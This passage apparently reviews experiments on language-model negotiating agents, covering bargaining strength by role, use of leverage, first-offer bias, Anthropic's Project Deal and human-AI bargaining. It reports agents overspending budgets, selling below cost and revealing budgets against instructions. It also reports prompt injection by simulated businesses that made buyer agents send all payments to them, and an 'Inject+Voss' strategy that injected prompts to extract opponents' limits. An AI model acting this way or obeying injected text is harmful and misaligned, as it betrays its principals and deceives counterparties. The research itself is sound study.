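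The baseline paired two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, as buyer and seller. When a weaker model replaced the seller, the average price fell by 14 percent with GPT-3.5, 8 percent with the small Qwen2.5-7B and 7 percent with the larger Qwen2.5-14B. When the same models replaced the buyer, the average price rose by only 1 to 2 percent.

The paper describes the sellers' losses as lower profit, but the percentages refer to the price, and profit can fall by much more. If a shop buys a television for $80 and sells it for $86 instead of $100, the price falls by 14 percent and the profit by 70 percent. The comparison also covers only the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, so it leaves out sales that a weak agent failed to make.

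The choice of seller generally mattered more than the choice of buyer. The average discounts that the nine buyers obtained from a GPT-3.5 seller differed by only 2.6 percentage points, while those that the nine sellers gave a GPT-3.5 buyer differed by 14.9 points. One possible reason is that both agents see the retail price. A good seller can refuse to move far from it, and even a poor buyer gets a large discount from a seller that gives in easily.

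As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its principal's budget in 12 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 6 percent. As sellers, they accepted prices below cost in 8 and 6 percent of cases, respectively. Buyers overspent most often when their budgets were small. Weak buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B, also tended to keep haggling after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out.

Buyers' agents with large budgets often told the seller how much they could spend, despite instructions to avoid this. The seller then asked for about that amount, and some agents accepted a price above retail. Even agents that didn't reveal their budget tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points larger at the budget that produced the hardest bargaining than at the one that produced the softest. Users might have saved money by giving such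 an agent a lower budget than their true one.

### Whether capability is one fixed number

If one bargaining weight described an agent in every deal, a model that bargains well as a buyer should also bargain well as a seller, against any opponent. Liang and Xu's results for three flagship models allow a direct test of this. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus for each pairing of buyer and seller models, with the buyer's model in the rows.

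| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 59% | 61% | 91% |

The buyer gets 79 percent when Gemini buys from Qwen and 61 percent when they swap roles. The average is 70 percent, so being the buyer seems to add 20 points to an equal split, and Gemini's greater skill seems to be worth 9. If one skill number per model were enough to predict the split, the buyer should also get about 70 percent when either model bargains with its own copy. But the buyer gets 54 percent when two copies of Gemini bargain and 91 percent when two copies of Qwen do, so one skill number per model predicts the split poorly.

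Scoring each model separately as a buyer and as a seller works much better. Adding the buyer's score to the seller's reproduces all nine results to within three percentage points. Qwen3-Max is the strongest buyer in the table against every seller and the weakest seller against every buyer. The ranking method in *PieArena* would not capture this, because it assumes that a role gives every model the same advantage.

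Separating the roles also changes which model looks strongest. When both buy from GPT-5.2, Qwen gets 59 percent and Gemini 54. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model when different companies' models meet, partly because it averaged 67 percent as a buyer. But half of Gemini's opponents in those games were Qwen sellers, which concede a lot, and Qwen never bought from itself in those games.

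*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, analyses such tables by treating the choice of a model as a move in a larger game, a "meta-game", and looking for its equilibria. In the table above, a buyer's principal does best with Qwen whichever model the seller uses. The seller's best reply to Qwen is GPT-5.2, which leaves the buyer with 59 percent. This pair is an equilibrium because neither principal would gain by switching models, though no overall ranking of the three models would have suggested it.

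A model's strength also depends on how it is allowed to communicate. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42 to 51 percent, but for two of Google's models the restriction favored sellers. The effect of instructions also varies by model and role. When buyers lost 10 percent of a deal's value per round of delay, five of the nine models earned more in that role if the prompt overstated the loss. As sellers, all nine did best on average with the true figure.

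Rankings change even more between kinds of games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) tests eight open-weight models in five single-round games. IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite model led in four of them and beat the 30-billion version in all five. Those four included a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. The 8-billion version of Meta's Llama came first in the fifth game, where two rival firms choose how much to produce. The scores measure net gain, so a small model's lead may partly reflect lower costs. None of the games involves back-and-forth haggling.

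Even within one game, the best agent depends on what the principal wants. Among the nine models in *The Automated but Risky Game*, o3 was the best at moving the price in its favor but completed few sales. GPT-4.1 earned the most in total as a seller, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but closed too few deals to match GPT-4.1's total. This smaller model also exceeded its budget less often than o3, in 0.4 percent of cases compared with 2.7 percent.

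General capability still matters. Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in their games across more than 30 models. But the trend is a poor guide for choosing between two good models from different companies. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) gives another reason for caution by examining hidden biases in how frontier models negotiate and cases where one model dominates another.

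A negotiator's position can affect the split more than which model it uses. In Liang and Xu's mixed pairings, changing which side was more patient moved the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points, while swapping which company's model bought and which sold moved it by 7 to 18 points. In negotiations between copies of the same model, the experiment's four main factors together explained only 15 percent of the variation in the split. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, and the company that made the model was not one of the four factors. A market simulation should therefore let the same pair of agents reach quite different splits from one deal to the next. A separate bargaining strength for each role, tested over a range of values, is a better starting point than a single fixed weight.

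### Invented values and artificial opponents

All these experiments tell the agent exactly what its principal wants. Real principals often have only a rough idea of the most they would pay, and some would rather overpay by five dollars than lose a bicycle they want. Part of a negotiator's job is to find out such preferences, and experiments with a fixed payoff formula don't test whether agents can do this. *The Automated but Risky Game* even uses GPT-4o's estimates for the sellers' wholesale costs. Trades in real belongings, as in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, at least have real consequences for the people involved.

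Liang and Xu also made both sides' patience public and set the value of leaving without a deal to zero. These choices make the effect of the model easier to isolate, but a seller with a better offer elsewhere may need different skills. Their agents used standard prompts, and the gains from scaffolding in *PieArena* suggest that a company that puts effort into its agent could change how the models rank.

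Another difficulty is that each agent's score depends on its opponent's habits. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and statistical agents in the same trading game. People playing against people gained about as much as language models playing against language models, but the two groups played differently. Language models usually accepted each other's cautious offers, which a person might reject.

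Comparing agents with a theoretical equilibrium does not fully solve this problem, because the equilibrium is the best strategy only if the other side follows it too. Gemini 3 Pro departed furthest from Liang and Xu's benchmark as a buyer in the mixed pairings, and earned extra money by doing so. Its aggressive opening offers worked because its opponents conceded more than rational bargainers would have.

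*TERMS-Bench* replaces the opponent with a program whose hidden preferences and rules the tester knows. The tester can then calculate how well an agent could have done and trace a shortfall to a particular weakness. According to Feedbagel's summary of *TERMS-Bench*, the leading models in a test of 13 agents nearly always reached a deal but differed widely in how much surplus they obtained, how they used the opponent's cues and how accurate their beliefs were. But because the opponent follows fixed rules, an agent can score well without learning to avoid tactics that might make a person feel cheated and walk out or tell other customers.

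## Experiments on whether agents use the leverage they have

Bargaining theorists usually assume that a seller with a rival offer of 85 dollars never settles for 70. A person is unlikely to forget the rival offer, but a language model's leverage is only text in a prompt, which the model has to turn into higher demands and slower concessions. Experimenters can test whether it does this by using the same model in different circumstances.

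### The same house in six situations

*LLM Rationalis?* tests whether agents use their leverage in the sale of a house. The seller will take no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, so an equal split gives a price of $230,000. Each of four small OpenAI models bargained with a copy of itself. The researchers wrote six scenarios in which one side was strong, one side was weak, or both sides were alike. A strong seller is in no hurry, while a weak one wants to sell "come what may" in a recession. A weak buyer lives in an apartment with small children, has a wife who keeps asking for a house, and has no other house in view.

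If agents used their position, a strong seller would get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer would pay less than a weak one. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby. In each column, the other side's position is neutral.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
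| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's buyer shows the expected pattern. Five of the eight comparisons show no difference, and o4-mini's seller got $8,700 less when it was strong than when it was weak. Without the description of the house, six of the eight comparisons show no difference. Two of the models seem to default to one price, near the top of the range for GPT-4.1-nano and at the bottom for GPT-4o-mini.

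To see how the agents got to these prices, the researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b × tanh(ax − c).

Here x is the turn number and y is the offer. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, so b is half the distance the offers can move and d is the middle of that range. The number a sets how fast the offers move, and c sets when. An older formula, based on a power of time, can describe someone who concedes early or late, but not someone who holds firm, gives way in the middle and then holds firm again.

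Suppose a seller's offers for the bicycle fall over ten rounds, with d at 85 dollars, b at 15 and the fastest drop in round five. If a is −1, the offers fall from 96 to 74 dollars between rounds four and six. If a is −0.2, the same fall takes all ten rounds. The concession-rigidity index measures how much of the negotiation lies outside the period of rapid concession:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T),

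where T is the number of rounds. The index is 0.87 for the sudden fall and 0.34 for the gradual one. A companion measure, burstiness, captures the peak speed of concession by multiplying a and b after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models often conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak, as measured by burstiness. The o4-mini buyer's score peaked at about 0.58 in the scenario where the buyer had the advantage. GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid when strong (0.71) than when weak (0.54), as a sensible negotiator might be, but without the description of the house it was more rigid when weak.

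The rigidity index is easy to misread because it measures when an agent concedes, not how much. The paper also describes it as the fraction of turns on which an agent refuses to concede, which is a different quantity. In a baseline game where neither side was stronger, GPT-4.1-mini's buyer scored 0.008, which the researchers took as a sign that it gave in too easily. But its offers centered on $225,000, which was also the median price, so it typically got the entire surplus. A buyer who hardly moves can apparently get the same score as one who concedes steadily.

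The human comparison comes from Heddaya and colleagues (2023), who had people negotiate the same sale. The median human price was $230,000, whether people talked or exchanged only numbers. The models' medians in the baseline game ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. Active listening and probing questions made up 30 percent of the human strategies and less than 5 percent of any model's. The o4-mini agents invented an alternative offer 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people. The human participants played only the balanced game, so their results show that people tend to split this surplus evenly, but not how well they would have used a strong position.

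Constant prices are also weaker evidence that agents ignore leverage than they seem. The scenarios changed the story around the sale but left both price limits alone, and none of the printed prompts puts a price on an alternative. In theory, a fallback of 225,000 dollars does not help a seller who can already get 230,000 if she has to leave the talks to use it. Time pressure should have mattered more, but the prompts gave no figure for the cost of delay. The buyer's prompts also name 225,000 dollars as a target, which probably explains why so many buyers opened there. The reversals are harder to dismiss, because no theory of bargaining predicts that a desperate seller will get more than a relaxed one.

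Agents respond much more to their bargaining position when their prompts state it in numbers. In the supply-contract experiment by Liang and Xu, the agents knew both sides' discount factors, and patience had a large effect on the split, even though nobody had told the agents how to turn patience into offers. The stronger response may be due to the numbers or to the models, several of which were larger and newer.

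### Knowing what the other side wants

Information about the other side is also leverage. A car dealer who knows that a buyer badly wants a luxury interior can charge more for it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use such information. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, trade-in value, model and warranty. Each agent's satisfaction was a weighted sum of the terms, from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal), and the researchers drew new weights at random for every trial.

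In some trials, one or both agents got a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The list came with advice to treat the other side's critical items as leverage and never to concede them without getting something in return. Each row of the table covers 100 trials.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's satisfaction | Seller's satisfaction | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
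| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's loss was small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain of 0.069 was not, and the gain was 0.070 when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Information also made the deals better overall, raising total satisfaction from 1.096 when neither side had the list to 1.148 when both did.

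The agents understood the list. In their logged reasoning, informed buyers had identified the other side's main priorities with over 70 percent accuracy by the middle of a negotiation. But they had trouble making offers. Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each new offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and whether it also improved the agent's own most important terms. A good negotiator links the two, for example by granting the luxury interior in return for a higher price.

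Sellers mostly made concessions without getting anything in return. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its preference in 63 to 91 percent of cases. When sellers gave up their preferred model or interior, the price was within 1,000 dollars of the price when the buyer gave way.

The researchers then made both agents write down, before every offer, what they would give and what they wanted for it. One buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a trade-in allowance of 7,000 dollars. The seller offered free accessories if the allowance went back to 5,000. Each proposal is a sensible trade, but the second undoes the first. Among informed agents, this template raised the rate of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent without making the deals more efficient.

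The instructions may have encouraged some of this generosity, since they told both agents that making a deal is important and that any deal better than walking away is better than no deal. But they don't explain why Qwen's sellers were so much softer than its buyers. DeepSeek's buyers were accommodating too, so the finding that sellers are soft is more robust than the finding that they are softer than buyers.

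### Opening offers and round numbers

In the car sales, the final price followed the first price that anyone proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. *The Illusion of Rationality* reports a similar pattern in a simpler game with two leading commercial models of late 2025. A seller with a cost between 20 and 40 haggles with a buyer who values the item at between 60 and 80, and neither knows the other's figure. Across 100 games between copies of the same model, the rank correlation between the seller's opening price and the final price, both expressed as fractions of the surplus, was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that games with higher openings always had higher final prices.

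Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and always sells at 45. If the cost is 20 and the buyer's value is 60, the opening price is 75 percent of the way from cost to value and the final price is 63 percent. If the cost is 40 and the value is 80, those fractions drop to 25 and 13 percent. They fall together even though neither price has changed.

This example is close to what the models did, because sellers with quite different costs opened at 50 or another multiple of five. The car study avoids this problem by comparing actual prices. But the agents in both studies chose their own opening prices, so neither study can show that a higher opening price causes a higher final price. That would require an experimenter to set the opening prices at random.

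Rigid openings may also explain why the split between buyer and seller changed with the size of the surplus, which is the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. The researchers varied this gap from 10 to 90. Sellers got the larger share when it was small and buyers got the larger share when it was large, with the switch at about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini. A seller who cannot see the buyer's limit and aims for 25 above cost would get most of a surplus of 30 but less than a third of a surplus of 90. Whatever the cause, a single bargaining weight cannot describe even two copies of the same model if the weight changes with the amount at stake.

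The models also differed in style. With the seller's cost fixed at 40 and the buyer's value at 60, Claude was the second-best seller of six models but did poorly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. In another game, one agent proposes how to divide some resources, and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. This veto should give the second agent strong leverage, but GPT-4.1 mini, in that role, let Gemini 2.5 Pro keep 83 units on average, far more than half.

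### Searching for alternatives

A better offer elsewhere gives a buyer leverage only if the buyer's agent finds it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors, ask the businesses' agents about prices and services, and pay for an offer. An order that meets all of the customer's requirements is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. A good agent therefore has to compare several offers.

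Most agents bought from whoever made the first proposal. Depending on the model and the market, first proposals won 60 to 100 percent of the time, and in most tests third proposals almost never won. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal in some tests. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent of the time in the contractor market. The bias came from the order in which proposals arrived. In a separate test, the larger models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results.

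Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, and the businesses in the test of search results were identical. The stronger evidence of harm comes from a market where businesses differed. Showing agents 100 search results instead of three lowered customers' total gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. More alternatives should never hurt a buyer who can ignore the extra ones. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better results. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome, so agents seem to struggle with long lists of mostly unsuitable businesses.

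Sellers have little reason to offer a good price to an agent that takes the first acceptable offer. If a buyer's agent accepts the first offer below $100, the seller who replies first can ask for $99, even if another seller would take $60. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to respond to this bias by investing in speed at the expense of quality.

A seller can also attack the buyer's alternatives directly. Some businesses in the simulation used prompt injection, hiding instructions for the agent in text it would read. In the most aggressive version, a business claimed that one rival had closed because of an E. coli outbreak and that the FBI was investigating others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every trick in the study. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send all payments to the cheating business.

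Search costs can keep agents from finding the best deal even when nobody interferes. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. Eight language models chose between coffee products and had to request each detail, such as the price or package weight, separately. When the goal was vague, they picked the lowest price per unit of weight in 89 percent of sessions if inspection was free, but in only 29 percent if each inspection carried a simulated cost of 10 dollars. They often missed the lower unit price because they never asked for the weight.

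That drop may be reasonable, since paying 10 dollars to save two on coffee loses money. But when the instructions named the lowest price per weight as the goal, the same cost lowered the figure only from 94 to 83 percent. The possible savings were no larger, so the wording of the goal seems to have determined how hard the agents searched. A principal who makes a vague request can therefore miss alternatives available in the market.

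### Instructions that change how an agent bargains

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) also tested the effect of instructions, through a competition with 253 entrants from more than 50 countries. Each entrant wrote a strategy in plain language, and all the strategies ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or the terms of a job. Liang and Xu cite larger totals, which appear to come from a later version of the paper.

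Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each strategy from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents were friendly and showed understanding of the other side, while dominant ones were assertive and focused on their own gain. Warm agents reached more deals in all three cases. In the lease and job cases, they also created more total value and earned more points. When only completed deals were counted, however, warm agents earned fewer points and no longer created more value. Dominant agents earned more points from completed deals but created less value, and dominance did not significantly affect how often they reached a deal.

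The value of warmth should therefore depend on the agent's outside option. Suppose a warm agent closes nine deals in ten and gains 28 dollars from each, while a cold one closes seven in ten and gains 33. If failure leaves the principal with nothing, the warm agent gains more on average, about 25 dollars against 23. If the principal can fall back on another offer worth 20 dollars, the cold agent's average is higher, about 29 dollars against 27. Entrants had to write a single strategy for all cases, so the competition did not test whether agents can adjust their warmth to their outside option themselves. The results are also correlational, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

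The strategy that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", created its own leverage by using prompt injection to make opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. It then answered any proposal worse than that with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question from the negotiation coach Chris Voss. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which sharply lowered its overall ranking.

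The agent with the best all-round strategy prepared before negotiating. In hidden notes, it worked out its goals, the value of each term, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value and the 99th for creating it. Planning helped here but not in the car sales, perhaps because this agent planned the whole negotiation in advance, whereas the car-sales template covered one offer at a time. However, one winner out of 253 is weak evidence for that explanation.

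### Newer models

*LLM Rationalis?* concludes that better models do not negotiate better, but it tested only four small models from 2024 and 2025. Newer evidence suggests that strong models can use at least some kinds of leverage. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues on adapting a product for one buyer, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol took almost full advantage of the right to name a price. This leverage is easy to use, though, because the other side can only accept or reject the price.

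More recently, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shopping agents, also reports a "strong primacy bias", a tendency to favor whatever comes first. The audit measures a marketing cue's influence by the price premium it can offset. If an agent is as willing to buy at 105 dollars with a badge as at 100 dollars without it, the badge is worth five dollars. The response to such cues was partly shared across models, so switching to another vendor's agent may not remove the weakness.

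Wadi and Ma's results are also from 2026, but Nordqvist does not name the eight models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models. The evidence that agents fail to use what they know comes from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025. The link between opening and final prices may also be weaker in models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A direct test would give the bicycle seller's agent a standing offer from another buyer and vary only the size of that offer. An agent that understands its position should get about the same price with a rival offer of 50 dollars as with one of 60, and should refuse anything below 85 when the rival offers 85. None of these experiments includes this test. Until one does, researchers who model markets should try several values for the share of their leverage that agents use, from none to all of it.

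## Experiments in which agents bargain for or against real people

An agent that represents a real person must first learn what that person wants, usually from a short conversation or a few written instructions. If the other side is also a person, the result may depend on how people behave towards software.

### A market for employees' belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long market in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style to negotiate. The answers went into the prompt of that employee's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's chat system without consulting anyone.

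Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and the same belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, but they did not learn which market would count until after a survey.

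Ordinary sales data cannot separate an agent's skill from its principal's position, because people with desirable goods may also buy better agents. In Project Deal, Anthropic assigned models to people at random, and each person offered the same belongings, with the same lowest prices, in every market. Anthropic could therefore compare results for the same person or item across markets, which canceled out anything constant about the owner or the item, such as the item's condition.

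Opus users completed 2.07 more deals on average than Haiku users. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. If the models were equally good, gaps this large would appear by chance about 3 percent of the time for sellers and 1.5 percent for buyers. Items were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered them, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

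One item, a broken folding bike, went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. In an all-Opus market, the seller's agent proposed $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they agreed on $65.

The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap probably overstates what the weaker buyers lost, because the two groups of deals involved different goods. For the same item, a Haiku buyer raised the price by $2.45 compared with an Opus buyer, which is closer to a measure of exploitation.

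Even this design does not hold the bargaining position completely fixed. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers bid against each other, and it sold for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Rival bidders are part of a seller's position, but here the agent's skill at running the sale may have attracted them. In an open market, capability includes finding alternatives. The price data also cover only items that sold, and Anthropic notes that its estimates may be too high if Opus was better at picking out promising deals.

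The participants were volunteers from a single office who traded small items with colleagues with their employer's money, so they had little reason to deceive anyone. Both models came from the company that ran the study. The gap could be larger or smaller between agents from rival developers, or in a market where sellers try to trick the buyers' agents.

### Whether people notice a weaker agent

The employees rated the weaker model's deals about as fair as the stronger model's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. The survey showed participants their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

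Twenty-eight people are too few to establish Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, though it may be true. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be significant by the usual standard. In this group, 61 percent did. If the same share of all users preferred Opus, a test of this size would miss it about five times in six. Only 61 of the 69 employees started the survey, and 52 finished it. Participants also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, and someone who got the snowboard he wanted may not care that he overpaid by a few dollars.

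If principals don't notice that their agent bargains poorly, competition between vendors will not protect them well, because they won't know to replace it. Anthropic could see the difference between agents in Project Deal because it ran the same market several times, which an ordinary seller cannot do.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates

The agents in Project Deal made every decision themselves, but many people would rather keep some control. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of sharing the work between a player and an AI agent. An advisor suggests a move, which the player can accept or change. A coach comments on a move the player has drafted. A delegate makes the move itself, and the player cannot veto it.

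In the experiment, 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth the same to everyone. The value of the other colors differed from player to player, and players did not know what those chips were worth to the others. On each of nine turns, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided whether to accept. Everyone played one game with each of the three kinds of AI help and could ignore the AI on any turn. The same agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three kinds, so differences between them should come from how the player and the AI shared control.

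The table shows how much of the largest possible joint gain the groups achieved and which kind of help participants said they would want if they played again.

| Help available | Share of possible joint gain | Participants who would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

People liked the advisor best, but their groups gained almost nothing from it. The delegate's advantage is promising but uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. The figure for groups without help also comes from an earlier experiment with other people, so participants were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

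Since the advisor and the delegate were the same agent, the likely explanation is that people spoiled some of its advice. They sent the advisor's recommended offers unchanged only 71 percent of the time. They were even less open to the coach when responding to an offer, keeping their original decision 96 percent of the time. Human players tend to favor swapping equal numbers of chips, which looks fair but rules out some good trades. Suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both Ana and Ben, and a red chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 40 cents to Ben. If Ana offers one red chip for one green one, Ben would lose 10 cents, so he refuses. If she gives ten red chips for six green ones, each of them gains a dollar. Zhu, Thain and colleagues found that delegates proposed more of these large, uneven swaps, and that players with an advisor or a coach tended to filter them out.

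The swaps also seem to have helped people who did not delegate. In games with a delegate available, players who never used it to make an offer gained an average of 21.8 percent of the group's possible surplus, compared with 20.1 percent for those who did and 17.9 percent for players in all-human groups. About half of the total improvement went to people who had not used the AI for their offers.

People chose whether to delegate, so those who did not may simply have been better players. However, players who did not use the advisor in the advisor games gained only 16.2 percent, which counts against this explanation. The gain for people who did not delegate is also no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the pattern is real, each player would do best if the others delegated.

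### When a person faces an AI agent

In the alternating-offers experiment by Fu and colleagues, 78 people from the University of Osaka's pool of volunteers, mostly students, played ten rounds each. One third bargained with other people and one third with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but at the end each person in this group had a 50 percent chance of receiving what an AI agent had earned against someone else instead of their own earnings.

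In theory, the player who moves first has a large advantage in this game because she also makes the last offer. In the third and final stage, she could keep nearly all 100 points. In the second stage, waiting for that is worth 60 points to her, so the other player would have to offer her 60 and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to him in the first stage, so she should open by offering him 16.

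Almost nobody made full use of the bargaining advantage that the rules gave them. People who moved first offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. Both the people and the model thus gave away much of their advantage, so a simulation that assumes players use it fully would be wrong about this game for humans and AI alike.

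People who moved first earned more against the AI than against other people, averaging 56.3 points compared with 51.4. GPT-5.4 turned down 41 of the 260 opening offers it received. It then offered its opponent 58 or 59 points on average and asked to keep about 42, which the delay had reduced to about 17. In all but one of these cases, it would have earned more by accepting the original offer. A person might reject a low offer out of anger and accept the loss, but a principal who sends an agent to make money would not want it to do the same. Fu and colleagues left the model's reasoning at its default setting, so a more carefully built agent might avoid this mistake.

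People accepted 85 percent of the unequal offers (those below 50 points) they received from other people and 86 percent of those from the AI. When the AI's earnings could go to another participant, they accepted 98 percent. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that responders did not want to harm another person. A higher cost of rejecting is probably not the reason, because under the payment rule there was a 50 percent chance that a player's own result would not count. This halved the expected cost of a rejection and should have made people more willing to reject, so the result supports Fu and colleagues' explanation. But the statistical test counts every decision separately even though only 26 people took part in each version, so the difference looks more certain than it is.

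Most commercial agents work for someone, so the version with a human beneficiary is more realistic. An agent might get more of its offers accepted by reminding the other side whom it represents, though people may feel less sympathy for a large company than for another student. The reminder might not bring the agent better offers, since people who moved first offered the AI an average of 38.3 points when its earnings could help a person, almost the same as when they could not.

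### Fairness and concession

*Choose Your Agent* took its chip game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Qian, Manning and colleagues. In that earlier experiment, 216 people played in all-human groups, and language models then played in separate groups with the same starting chips and values. In games with three chip colors, the people achieved 59 percent of the possible joint gain and the best language models achieved 62 percent.

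The people mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, even though they were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. Many described fairness or cooperation as part of their strategy. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often offered more chips than they requested, up to five for one, and sometimes proposed trades that would have left them worse off. They also tended to give up chips early that they later needed for a better deal.

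A program designed for the game did better than both groups, achieving up to 80 percent. It estimated what each chip was worth to the others and proposed whatever trade promised it the largest expected gain. The other players often refused, because it asked for more chips than it gave, but the trades that went through were valuable. (It played only against copies of itself, which accepted any trade that left them better off. People might have punished it for greed.)

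Qian and colleagues suggest that people may bargain harder once they realize that language models concede easily. The Osaka results partly fit this prediction, since people offered the AI less than they offered each other. But their offers fell over the ten rounds at about the same rate whether the opponent was a human or an AI, so people seem to have been learning how the game works rather than discovering a weakness particular to the AI. Both models in the chip game date from 2024, so their generosity is weak evidence of how current agents bargain.

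AI agents are sometimes the tougher negotiators. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers negotiated with language models playing suppliers. The results were mostly similar to negotiations between people, but the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Such a retailer has to calculate how much unsold stock might cost, which may be harder for a person than judging whether a split is fair.

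### Whether an agent copies its principal

Economic models often treat an agent as a faithful copy of its principal. Another common view is that AI agents will remove the differences between people, because everyone's agent will bargain equally well. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) tested both ideas by having people write instructions for agents that negotiated over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving a surplus of $4,000 to divide.

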